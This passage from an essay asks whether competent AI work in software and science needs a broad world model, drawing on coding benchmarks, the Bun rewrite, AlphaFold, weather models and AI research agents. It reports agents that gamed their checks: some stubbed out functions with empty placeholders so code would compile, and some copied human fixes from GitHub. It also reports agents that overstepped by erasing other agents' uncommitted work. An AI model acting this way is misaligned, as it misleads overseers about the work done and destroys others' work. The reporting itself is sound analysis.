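They also tested a simplified recovery method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 random steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But the experimenters had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent's choices, but the claim that agents need one depends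 on the proof.

Two later papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, though the random case requires *δ* below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires competence only on average over a set of test goals. These extensions matter because no agent doing real work sees everything or is competent at every task.

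### What the model has to cover

The theorem shows that the agent has a model of the environment its goals cover. A chess engine that could reach many kinds of position on request would need a model of chess, including how opponents reply, but not of the tournament hall, because no goal concerns the hall and nothing in it changes what a move does. Nayebi writes that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

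To get from here to a broad world model, we need a further argument:

1. An agent that can achieve many multi-step goals in an environment has a model of that environment.
2. The environment of software engineering, research or negotiation includes people, firms and nature.
3. So an agent that is competent at such work has a model of people, firms and nature.

The theorem supports the claim that competence implies a model, but it measures competence against the best possible agent, whereas employers compare workers with other workers. Nobody knows how well a perfect negotiator would do, and an excellent human one may achieve only a tenth as much. That would make *δ* 0.9, and at depth 21 the error bound for an event with probability 0.7 would be 0.46, which is nearly useless. Greater depth would compensate, and at depth 2,001 the bound would fall to 0.046. The theorem therefore supports the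 claim most strongly for agents that carry out very long projects, and less strongly for agents that do a week's work as well as a human colleague.

The claim about what the environment includes is ambiguous. An office carpet is part of a programmer's surroundings, but she doesn't need a model of it. People and firms matter only if the agent's goals concern them or if they affect whether the agent succeeds. Nobody outside a chess game affects which moves win, but a legislature can change the tax rules that payroll software has to apply. An agent that modeled only the code could correctly expect a payroll program to work last year, but it would not foresee the wrong payslips the program produces under this year's rules.

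Even then, a crude model may be enough. An agent could assume that a client rejects three designs in ten at random, without understanding any psychology. This works if nothing the agent sees would let it predict which designs he will reject. But if the client's emails contain hints about what he dislikes, an agent that ignores them will do worse than one that understands them. An agent therefore needs to know more about people the more its success depends on predicting them, which varies greatly between jobs.

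### Putting the world into a specification

A system can do competent work without a broad model of the world if people first work out which facts matter and write them down as a specification. The system then has to deal only with the specification.

A manager can reduce the job of writing a hospital's weekly nursing rota to rules, such as at least two nurses on each ward at night and no more than 48 hours a week for anyone. A narrow program can then search through possible rotas and find an excellent one without any model of nurses as people who fall ill, have children and quarrel with one another. In the theorem's terms, the manager has replaced the hospital, a large environment that includes people, with a small one that contains only names, shifts and rules.

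The obvious reply is that writing the specification is part of the work. A rota can satisfy every rule and still leave a newly qualified nurse in charge of intensive care at night. The manager notices the problem because she knows what happens in intensive care, and she adds a rule. When flu leaves two wards without enough staff, she has to decide which rules to relax. To automate her whole job, a hospital would have to automate these decisions too.

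Wentworth's theorem helps explain why they take so much knowledge. A finished specification fixes in advance which problem the program has to solve, so the program needs information only about that problem. Like the traveller who learns her destination at the airport, the manager doesn't know which complaint or emergency will come next, so she has to keep in mind whatever might bear on any of them.

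This reply is correct about whole occupations, but it does not show that every valuable task requires a broad model. If the rules last for months, the program saves the manager hours every week while she supplies the knowledge of the world. People can extend this arrangement by combining several narrow tools. The objection succeeds where a specification stays valid long enough to save more work than it took to write. It is much weaker where the specification keeps changing during the work, as when one experiment determines what the next should test, or when a programmer discovers halfway through that the customer wanted something else. Someone with a broad model then has to intervene so often that the narrow system saves little work.

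### Why a broad world model is not yet general intelligence

Even if a job requires a broad world model, that is less than general intelligence, because an agent can have such a model and still be slow to learn anything new. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't limit how much experience the agent needed to acquire its model. It could apply to an agent that needed the equivalent of ten thousand years in an office, but that agent would score badly on Chollet's measure. Richens and colleagues also prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, but they don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan.

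The model also describes an environment with fixed laws. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. Suppose a pressure gauge and a warning lamp always change together. An agent that knows how each of its actions affects the pair can achieve every goal involving them. If an engineer then disconnects the lamp, the agent needs to know whether the lamp was driving the gauge or the gauge was driving the lamp, and it may not be able to work this out from the transition probabilities.

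Nayebi shows that they also don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The robot's model may give the door a 70 per cent chance of opening if the robot pushes it and a 10 per cent chance if the robot waits. Those probabilities don't settle whether a door that opened after a push would have opened anyway. Scientists and accident investigators have to answer questions of this kind, so they need more than the theorem guarantees.

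However, a broad model may be dangerous enough to be a problem for the safety proposal, even without the rest of general intelligence. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model can in principle serve any well-defined goal in its environment, including goals that nobody trained the agent to pursue. If an office agent can predict how customers will react to an honest letter, it may also be able to predict their reaction to a dishonest one. To use that ability, it would still need a goal that dishonesty served and enough planning skill to work out what to write.

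## What does software engineering demand beyond writing code?

Writing code is only part of a software engineer's job, and the other parts depend more on knowing about the world. Coding itself looks well suited to a narrow system, because a computer can try something and check the result, as in chess, and programmers have published an enormous number of examples.

### The parts of the job

Besides writing code, software engineering involves finding out what users want, deciding how to organise the program, testing and reviewing it, and keeping it working for years while the systems around it change. Most teams record this work in a similar way. A request or bug report becomes a ticket, also called an issue. An engineer changes a copy of the code, saves the changes in small bundles called commits, and submits them as a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to review them. If the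 colleagues approve, they merge the changes into the main version, which the team periodically packages as a release for users. A coding agent is an AI system that can take a ticket and work through several of these steps by itself, reading and editing files and running tests.

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) gives reasons to think that writing the code is the easier part of software engineering. It divides the difficulty of software into essential and accidental. Essential difficulty comes from working out the concepts that make up a program: what data it keeps, how the items relate, and what should happen in each case. Accidental difficulty comes from expressing those concepts in a programming language and getting them to run on a particular machine. Brooks thought the hard part was "the specification, design, and testing of this conceptual construct", and called syntax errors "fuzz"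 by comparison. Better languages and faster machines had helped mostly by reducing accidental work. He predicted that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Even eliminating accidental work would do that only if it took up more than nine tenths of their time.

Brooks also traced some of the essential difficulty to the world outside the program. Software has to conform to human institutions, whose rules are often arbitrary. An engineer who writes payroll software can't change the tax code to make her program simpler.

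In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem at hand, rather than to produce programs. In this sense of "theory", which Naur took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, a person who has the theory of something can do it, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a payroll system can say which fact about the world each part deals with, why the part works as it does, and where a new tax rule should go.

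Naur's evidence included the case of a team that set out to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The team had the full code, extensive documentation and access to the original developers. It still proposed patches that ignored what the existing design could already do, and the original developers spotted the problem immediately. Naur thought that programs decay when people modify them without having the theory, even if each patch works.

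A language model can now read a large program in minutes and answer questions about it, so it can evidently reconstruct some of the theory from the text. But it can't recover anything nobody wrote down. If a program waits 30 seconds before retrying because a bank once asked for that delay over the phone, the code may contain only the number 30. Brooks and Naur were writing about people, and they identified the difficulty but didn't measure how broad a range of abilities it takes to overcome it.

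### A ticket about double charges

An online shop's support desk files a ticket: "Some customers say we charged them twice. Please fix."

When customers complain that they were charged twice, the engineer has to work out what they mean. Some may have paid only once but seen two entries in their banking app, because banks often reserve the money for a card payment before transferring it, and the app may briefly show both. Others may have ordered twice on purpose and forgotten. To separate these cases from real faults, she needs to know things about payments and users that she can't learn from the code.

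She then searches the shop's records and finds 212 orders with two completed payments, each pair about 30 seconds apart. The code explains the interval: the shop's server sends a charge request to a payment company, waits 30 seconds for a reply and, if none arrives, sends the request again. On a busy afternoon, the payment company carried out the first request but replied too late. This step takes the code, the firm's records and one piece of general programming knowledge, that a missing reply doesn't mean the request failed.

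The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the shop attaches to each request. If the payment company receives the same label again, it returns the earlier result instead of making a new charge. Adding a label takes a few lines of code, but choosing one is harder. If the shop uses the order number, a customer whose bank declines her first card may be unable to pay with a second, because the payment company repeats the refusal. If the label combines the customer, item and price, someone who buys the same present for each of two nieces is charged for only one. The engineer has to decide what counts as a single purchase, which requires understanding how people shop. She creates a new label each time a customer presses "pay" and has the server reuse that label when it retries the request.

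The engineer can test the fix using only the code, by writing a fake payment service that charges the card but never responds, then checking that the customer is charged only once. Reviewing the fix requires knowledge of the firm, because a colleague has to remember that subscriptions renew through another part of the program with the same fault, and that the accountants' nightly report counts payment requests.

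The 212 customers still want their money back. A few have already reclaimed it through their banks, so if the shop refunds everyone automatically, it will pay those customers twice. Consumer law may determine how quickly the shop must pay and whether it owes anything for overdraft fees. The shop also has to decide when to release the fix, since its biggest sale starts tomorrow and a new fault in the payment code could stop every order. A year later, the shop moves to a payment company that stores labels for only a day, and whoever handles the move has to know why the labels are there.

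The few lines of the fix and their test were the only parts of the work that required nothing beyond code, but most of the rest did not obviously need general intelligence either. Card payments are a fairly limited subject, and a developer could train a system on them. A new employee, however intelligent, would not know about the accountants' report on her first morning. She would have to ask or look it up, and so would an AI system.

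Software engineering calls for broad knowledge mainly because tickets vary so much. The next one may concern blind users or Brazilian invoices. A system that only maintained one firm's payment code might need only modest knowledge of the world. A system that replaced the engineer would need much more, and it would also have to learn new facts about the firm as quickly as she does.

### Passing tests and finishing the job

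AI developers usually measure coding ability with automatic tests. SWE-bench, a widely used set of problems published in 2023, consists of resolved issues from 12 open-source projects. A model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Tests that the model can't see then check whether its change fixes the issue without breaking anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Tests like these wouldn't cover most of the work on the double-charge ticket.

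METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares this kind of scoring with human judgement. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempt 18 tickets from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests 38 per cent of the time. Reviewers inspected 15 of its pull requests and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one still had a fault in its core functionality. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken people.

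Four pull requests are a very small sample, and the reviewers were not in charge of the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger comparison. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, judged 296 pull requests by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68 per cent of the human-written changes. Maintainers evidently disagree even about good work, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests would still have failed review.

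Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the approval rate hardly rose, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then mostly improved the quality. The newest model compared dates from September 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

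METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the code after reading the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also remove many of the faults, since projects can write down their conventions. The comparison is good evidence that tests leave out much of what maintainers want, but weak evidence that meeting those requirements takes general intelligence.

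The tests also have faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws. One ticket was for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the ticket, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another case, the tests checked for three faults, only one of which was described in the ticket.

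Scores can also be too high. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce details of some of the human solutions, presumably because those solutions were in their training data. It recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, instead, and the pass rate of leading models on that set rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

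OpenAI attributes these flaws partly to where the problems came from. Contributors to a project often work out what they want through long discussion, and the ticket, the final code and the tests each capture only part of it. This fits Brooks's view that specification is much of the work. Trained engineers collecting self-contained coding problems from real projects often chose tickets with too little information to determine the right answer.

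### More code and few more releases

If writing code were the main obstacle to producing software, tools that write it quickly should lead to much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

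They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as a developer types. Interactive agents edit many files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents take a task and return with a pull request. Developers who used all three made 180 per cent more commits, but they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. The separate effects of the first two generations, about half a year after adoption, show the same decline:

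| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

People may adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who had adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI. These developers' commits rose by 23 per cent in the long run, far less than the 109 per cent for interactive agents.

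Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish, and they haven't become much faster at this. The economists estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort to match, while far above one, plentiful code could largely make up for scarce effort. Their estimate is 0.25, so code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. But they inferred this number from the pattern in the table and did not observe reviewers falling behind, so the pattern could have other causes.

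Several of those causes have nothing to do with intelligence. The autonomous agents in the data cannot publish releases themselves, so Demirer and colleagues did not estimate their effect on releases. A brilliant human contractor without permission to publish would also have produced none. Agents tend to write wordier code, which inflates the number of lines. A team that publishes on the first of every month may put twice as much into each release, which increases its output but not its number of releases.

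Customers may also be a bottleneck, since better programming doesn't give people more time to use apps. New apps became more common in most of the four online marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data are consistent with either explanation.

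Agents' lack of ability probably still explains some of the gap. Reviewers are slow partly because they must look for faults like those METR's maintainers found, and firms withhold the power to publish partly because they don't trust agents' judgement. Interactive agents had about three times the effect of autocomplete on commits but only twice its effect on releases. This could be because people were the limit or because the newer tools had improved mainly at writing code. Separating these explanations would require giving agents the same information and authority as human engineers and comparing what each group published.

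### The Bun port

In one recent project, there was little uncertainty about what the code should do. Bun is a popular toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. He was the only engineer supervising the work, which used up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time. The computing would have cost a customer about $165,000. He thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

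Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has a stake in the story. Some outside evidence supports part of it. Willison (2026), a software developer, examined his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found signs that it already contained the new version of Bun.

Sumner first spent three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. One copy of Claude then translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. When the files were complete, the Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through. Finally, the agents ran Bun's existing tests. People had written these in TypeScript, so the same tests could check either version. On one operating system, the tests made more than 1.3 million checks. Sumner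 merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms he was using.

The old program and its tests served as the specification, so an agent could check what the old program did whenever it had to know what the new one should do. Nobody had to ask users what they wanted, and the requirements did not change during the 11 days. These conditions resembled those that made chess easy for narrow systems, with a fixed goal and a quick way to check progress. They existed only because Sumner and others had spent five years finding out what users wanted from Bun and recording the answers in code.

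Even this specification had gaps. Sumner reports that the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from an instruction inside a check. Zig runs the code inside such a check in every version of a program, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive. The Zig and Rust lines looked almost identical, and the tests had not caught the difference.

Sumner also made the decisions the specification did not cover. He judged that a rewrite was worth attempting and that translating everything at once would be easier than going piece by piece. When agents began replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders so that the code would compile, he changed their instructions. He also insisted that the translation keep the old program's structure, so that anyone who understood the Zig version would understand the Rust one. In Naur's terms, he was protecting his team's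 theory of the program, since a redesign might have passed the same tests but left nobody who knew how Bun worked.

The port is strong evidence that AI can do an enormous amount of programming when a full specification exists. But Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a general model, so the port is not evidence that a narrow system could do the same. His guide and the instructions he kept revising were in English. A system trained only to translate Zig into Rust might also have managed, but there is relatively little Zig code to learn from, and no one seems to have tried. Programming contests allow a more direct comparison, because developers have entered them with both specialised and general models.

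### Code as a means of action

Code can operate almost any digital tool, whereas a chess program's moves affect only the board. Most online services accept instructions from programs as well as people, so a program can send an email, transfer money, rent a computer or start a laboratory robot. A system that can write programs and has permission to run them does not need its developer to build a separate tool for each action. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, skill at code turns one affordance, running programs, into many.

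Agents sometimes use this freedom in ways that nobody planned. In METR's 2025 comparison, several agents found the human solution on GitHub instead of writing their own fix, and METR had to discard those attempts. During the Bun port, some agents ran commands that set aside or erased uncommitted changes in a folder they shared with other agents, so Sumner forbade those commands. He also had the operating system cap the memory and processing power available to the tests, some of which started thousands of programs at once, because he needed stronger isolation than asking the agents could provide.

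Code can also make up for some missing skills. A coding agent that plays chess badly can download a chess engine, and one that knows little chemistry can search a chemical database or train a small model on published measurements. This has limits, because the agent must know what to look for and recognise a useful answer. Some skills are also hard to replace with code. An agent can write a program that sends a million emails, but the program does not make the emails persuasive. Still, keeping chemistry out of a coding system's training would limit the system less than it seems if it could acquire the chemistry later.

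Anyone who wants a safe coding system therefore has to restrict what it can access as well as what it knows. An agent on a sealed computer, without internet access or passwords, can still write and test a great deal of code, and could probably have done much of the Bun port. It could not have resolved the double-charge ticket, which required reading customers' payment records, consulting the payment company's documentation, changing a live shop and returning the money. An agent with the passwords to refund 212 customers could also refund people the shop owes nothing.

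## How much of science can specialised systems do?

A software engineer can usually find someone who knows what a program should do, but a scientist is often trying to find out something nobody knows yet, which makes it hard to write a test for the answer. Even so, one of the greatest successes of any narrow system is in biology. How far narrow systems can go in science depends on which part of the work they have to do.

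### The stages of a research project

Suppose a standard malaria drug stops curing patients in one province, and a biologist hears about it.

A scientist has to decide whether a problem is worth two years of her time. That depends on what other groups are already doing, what her laboratory can measure, who would fund the work, and what a health ministry could do with the answer. It would be hard to train a narrow system to make this decision, because nobody has a large collection of research questions labelled by how valuable they turned out to be, and a question's value can take decades to become clear.

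If she goes ahead, she needs hypotheses. The parasite may have changed the protein the drug attaches to, it may be pumping the drug out of its cells, or the pharmacies may be selling fake drugs. A system trained on parasite genetics could rank ten thousand mutations by how likely they are to cause resistance, but it could not suggest looking at the pharmacies.

A good experiment gives different results depending on which hypothesis is true. Designing one takes judgement, but much of the work that follows, such as growing parasites, measuring doses and reading genomes, is routine. Machines already do a lot of this work, and some of it, such as reading a genome, clearly doesn't require general intelligence.

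Interpreting the results is less routine. If most of the resistant parasites carry the same mutation, it may cause the resistance, or they may have inherited it along with the mutation that does. A contaminated sample could produce the same pattern. The biologist has to think of these explanations before she can rule them out, and textbooks won't list some of them, such as a fault specific to her freezer.

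Then she has to persuade other people. Reviewers will ask why she didn't use some other method, and the ministry will ask whether to change the drug it buys for four million people.

Narrow systems can already do some of the middle steps. For example, a program can predict in minutes the shape of the protein that the drug attaches to.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its function in the body depends largely on that shape. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), experimenters had determined the structures of around 100,000 proteins, out of billions with known amino acid sequences. AlphaFold, which Jumper's team built at Google's DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence.

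The program also receives the sequences of related proteins from other organisms, lined up so that matching positions are in the same column. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change to one during evolution may spoil the fit unless the other changes too. Positions that tend to change together across these sequences are therefore probably close to each other. If experimenters have solved the structures of a few similar proteins, the program can use those as well.

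AlphaFold's neural network keeps two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the protein chain, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions. The network passes information between the tables through 48 blocks of calculations. If position A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C, so the designers made the network update the entry for each pair using the entries that link both positions to a third. The last part of the network turns the tables into coordinates for every atom except hydrogen. The network then repeats the process using its own output, and it estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

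Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold on structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by April 2018. They also used an early version to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the real structures. This gave them extra training examples, a little as self-play did for AlphaZero. The main training took about eleven days. It involved no ordinary text, and AlphaFold can't explain what a protein does.

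This task therefore does not require general intelligence, either in the system that performs it or as a step in training that system, since DeepMind never had to build a general model.

The evidence that AlphaFold works is unusually good. In a contest called CASP, teams predict structures that experimenters have recently solved but not yet published. To score a prediction, the assessors can lay it over the true structure and measure the distance, *d*, between the predicted and true positions of a particular carbon atom in each of the *N* amino acids. The root-mean-square deviation is then

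√[(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / *N*]

Squaring the errors makes a few badly misplaced atoms count heavily, so Jumper and colleagues leave out the worst 5 per cent. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold's median error on this measure was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. On 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close match in the training data, AlphaFold's median error was 1.46 ångströms.

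### What people had already supplied

DeepMind did not have to decide what AlphaFold should predict or how to judge its success. Biologists had been asking how to predict a protein's structure from its sequence for more than 50 years before AlphaFold provided a way to do it, and they had already agreed on how to test the predictions. CASP, which tests such predictions, began in 1994, and *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes how independent assessors compare them with structures that other groups determine by experiment.

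AlphaFold also did not have to collect the data. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, an article for a prize that AlphaFold won, credits decades of experimental work on protein structures. Other scientists had gathered the protein sequences, and one of the collections AlphaFold searches contains more than two billion, many from microbes in soil and seawater.

AlphaFold's weaknesses show how much it depends on this inheritance. Its accuracy drops substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available, and it is much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other kinds of chain. Jumper and colleagues write that AlphaFold generally produces the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. This is very useful for proteins that resemble those experimenters have studied, but less useful for new kinds of protein.

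AlphaFold was still a major achievement. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that, after decades of effort, experimentally determined structures covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins. The team then applied AlphaFold to almost all human proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold did only one step of the research that led to the prize. People chose the problem, discarded the design they had entered in the previous contest, and worked out which parts of the new one mattered.

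### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have had similar success with specialised AI models. A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which meteorologists call an analysis. A supercomputer then solves the equations of physics to work out what happens next. Instead of solving these equations, a specialised AI model learns to predict each past analysis from the one before it, as Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the new starting point and repeats the step.

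In 2023 Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast beat the leading physics-based system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). The American weather agency, NOAA, has since put its own model into service. It uses up to 99.7 per cent less computing than the conventional one, according to ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*.

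The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the world's best physics-based forecasting systems, adopted a learned model alongside it in 2025. The model produces an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts, and the spread among them shows how uncertain the weather is. ECMWF reports gains of up to 20 per cent over physics-based ensembles on many measures, including surface temperature. But the learned ensemble has grid points 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 for the physics-based one, and ECMWF still calls the physics-based system indispensable for fine detail and for processes linking the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth.

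Early learned models also tended to produce forecasts that were too smooth. When a storm could hit either Hamburg or Copenhagen, a model can reduce its average error by predicting moderate wind over both, even though that will not happen. ECMWF trained its ensemble with a different score, so here, too, people had to notice that minimising average error led to unrealistic forecasts.

Learned weather models have not entirely replaced physics-based forecasting. Several that ECMWF ran daily until this year took their starting conditions from its physics-based system, according to ECMWF's *Farewell to the external AI models*. In NOAA's first tests, combining learned and physics-based forecasts worked better than using either alone.

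Weather forecasting suits a narrow system about as well as any science can. The question is the same every day, the records cover decades, and each forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather. Climate scientists study the same atmosphere, but their questions are much harder for such a system to learn to answer. If a climate scientist asks what summers would be like with twice as much carbon dioxide in the air, there are no records of such summers to learn from, and she needs an answer before any occur.

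### Two research projects without an answer key

AlphaFold and GraphCast each do one step of a research project, so we can infer little from their success about whether an AI system could do a whole project. Developers have tried to test this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop.

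But reviewers' judgement is unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

For these reasons, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave AI agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for.

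The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments, and internet access. They did all the engineering, searched the literature, repaired their computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. Nine of the 11 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had asked beforehand expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

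The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents tested these hypotheses on small sets of hand-picked or artificial data and abandoned them when the tests failed. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, though it had about 110 hours left.

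The agent that had discarded all its approaches then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap", because the failure of a few methods doesn't show that all methods must fail. The finished papers were also hard to read. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text, whereas the human authors had used 15.

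Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also dropped attractive claims that their data did not support. But neither agent started again with a better design, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got much the same result, although this agent did find a realistic dataset. It spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

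This evidence comes from only two projects. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities at this kind of research, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the graders objected to the quality of the reasoning, which more computing would not obviously have improved.

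These agents' failure at research shows that current methods produce engineering skill more easily than research judgement. It does not show that research requires general intelligence, since the agents were built on general models and still failed. Research judgement would presumably be no easier to produce in a narrow system.

### A project with a score

Agents built on similar models have done far better on projects that came with a score. The aim of one project was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. This normally makes the strong model perform worse than it would if trained on correct answers, and the score was the share of that gap that a method recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in a week. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that Claude agents recovered 97 per cent in about 800 hours of combined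 work, which cost around $18,000.

This was also AI research, so the subject can't explain the difference. An agent with a score to improve can try hundreds of variations and keep whatever works, without any idea of what would make an interesting paper. The comparison is imperfect because the budgets and set-ups differed, but the result fits the evidence from software, where agents could do an enormous amount of work once they had a full specification.

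Judgement may be improving too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) compares the next steps that people and models chose during research sessions. Anthropic's best model made a better choice than the human 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Those were choices within a project already under way. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also made sensible small decisions, but they misjudged whether to continue at all.

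### The laboratories' own figures

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much of their research AI systems now do. OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition does not include choosing the task, and OpenAI says people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

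Even on well-defined tasks, the agents often needed help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those where the outcome was unclear.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six kinds of research work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share. This may understate the agents' role in planning, because OpenAI measured output by the amount of text. A decision to abandon a project can be written in one sentence, while a tool built for it may take ten thousand lines of code. Agents could make half of a laboratory's important decisions and planning would still be a small part of what they wrote.

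Anthropic says Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from start to finish after a general instruction, under human supervision, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself*. In about 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction. It does none of the work entirely on its own.

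The scale came from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, but Anthropic applied it to its own work and used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overrate work that resembles their own, the figure is too high. Surveying staff instead might not be better. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed an earlier Anthropic report, METR pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

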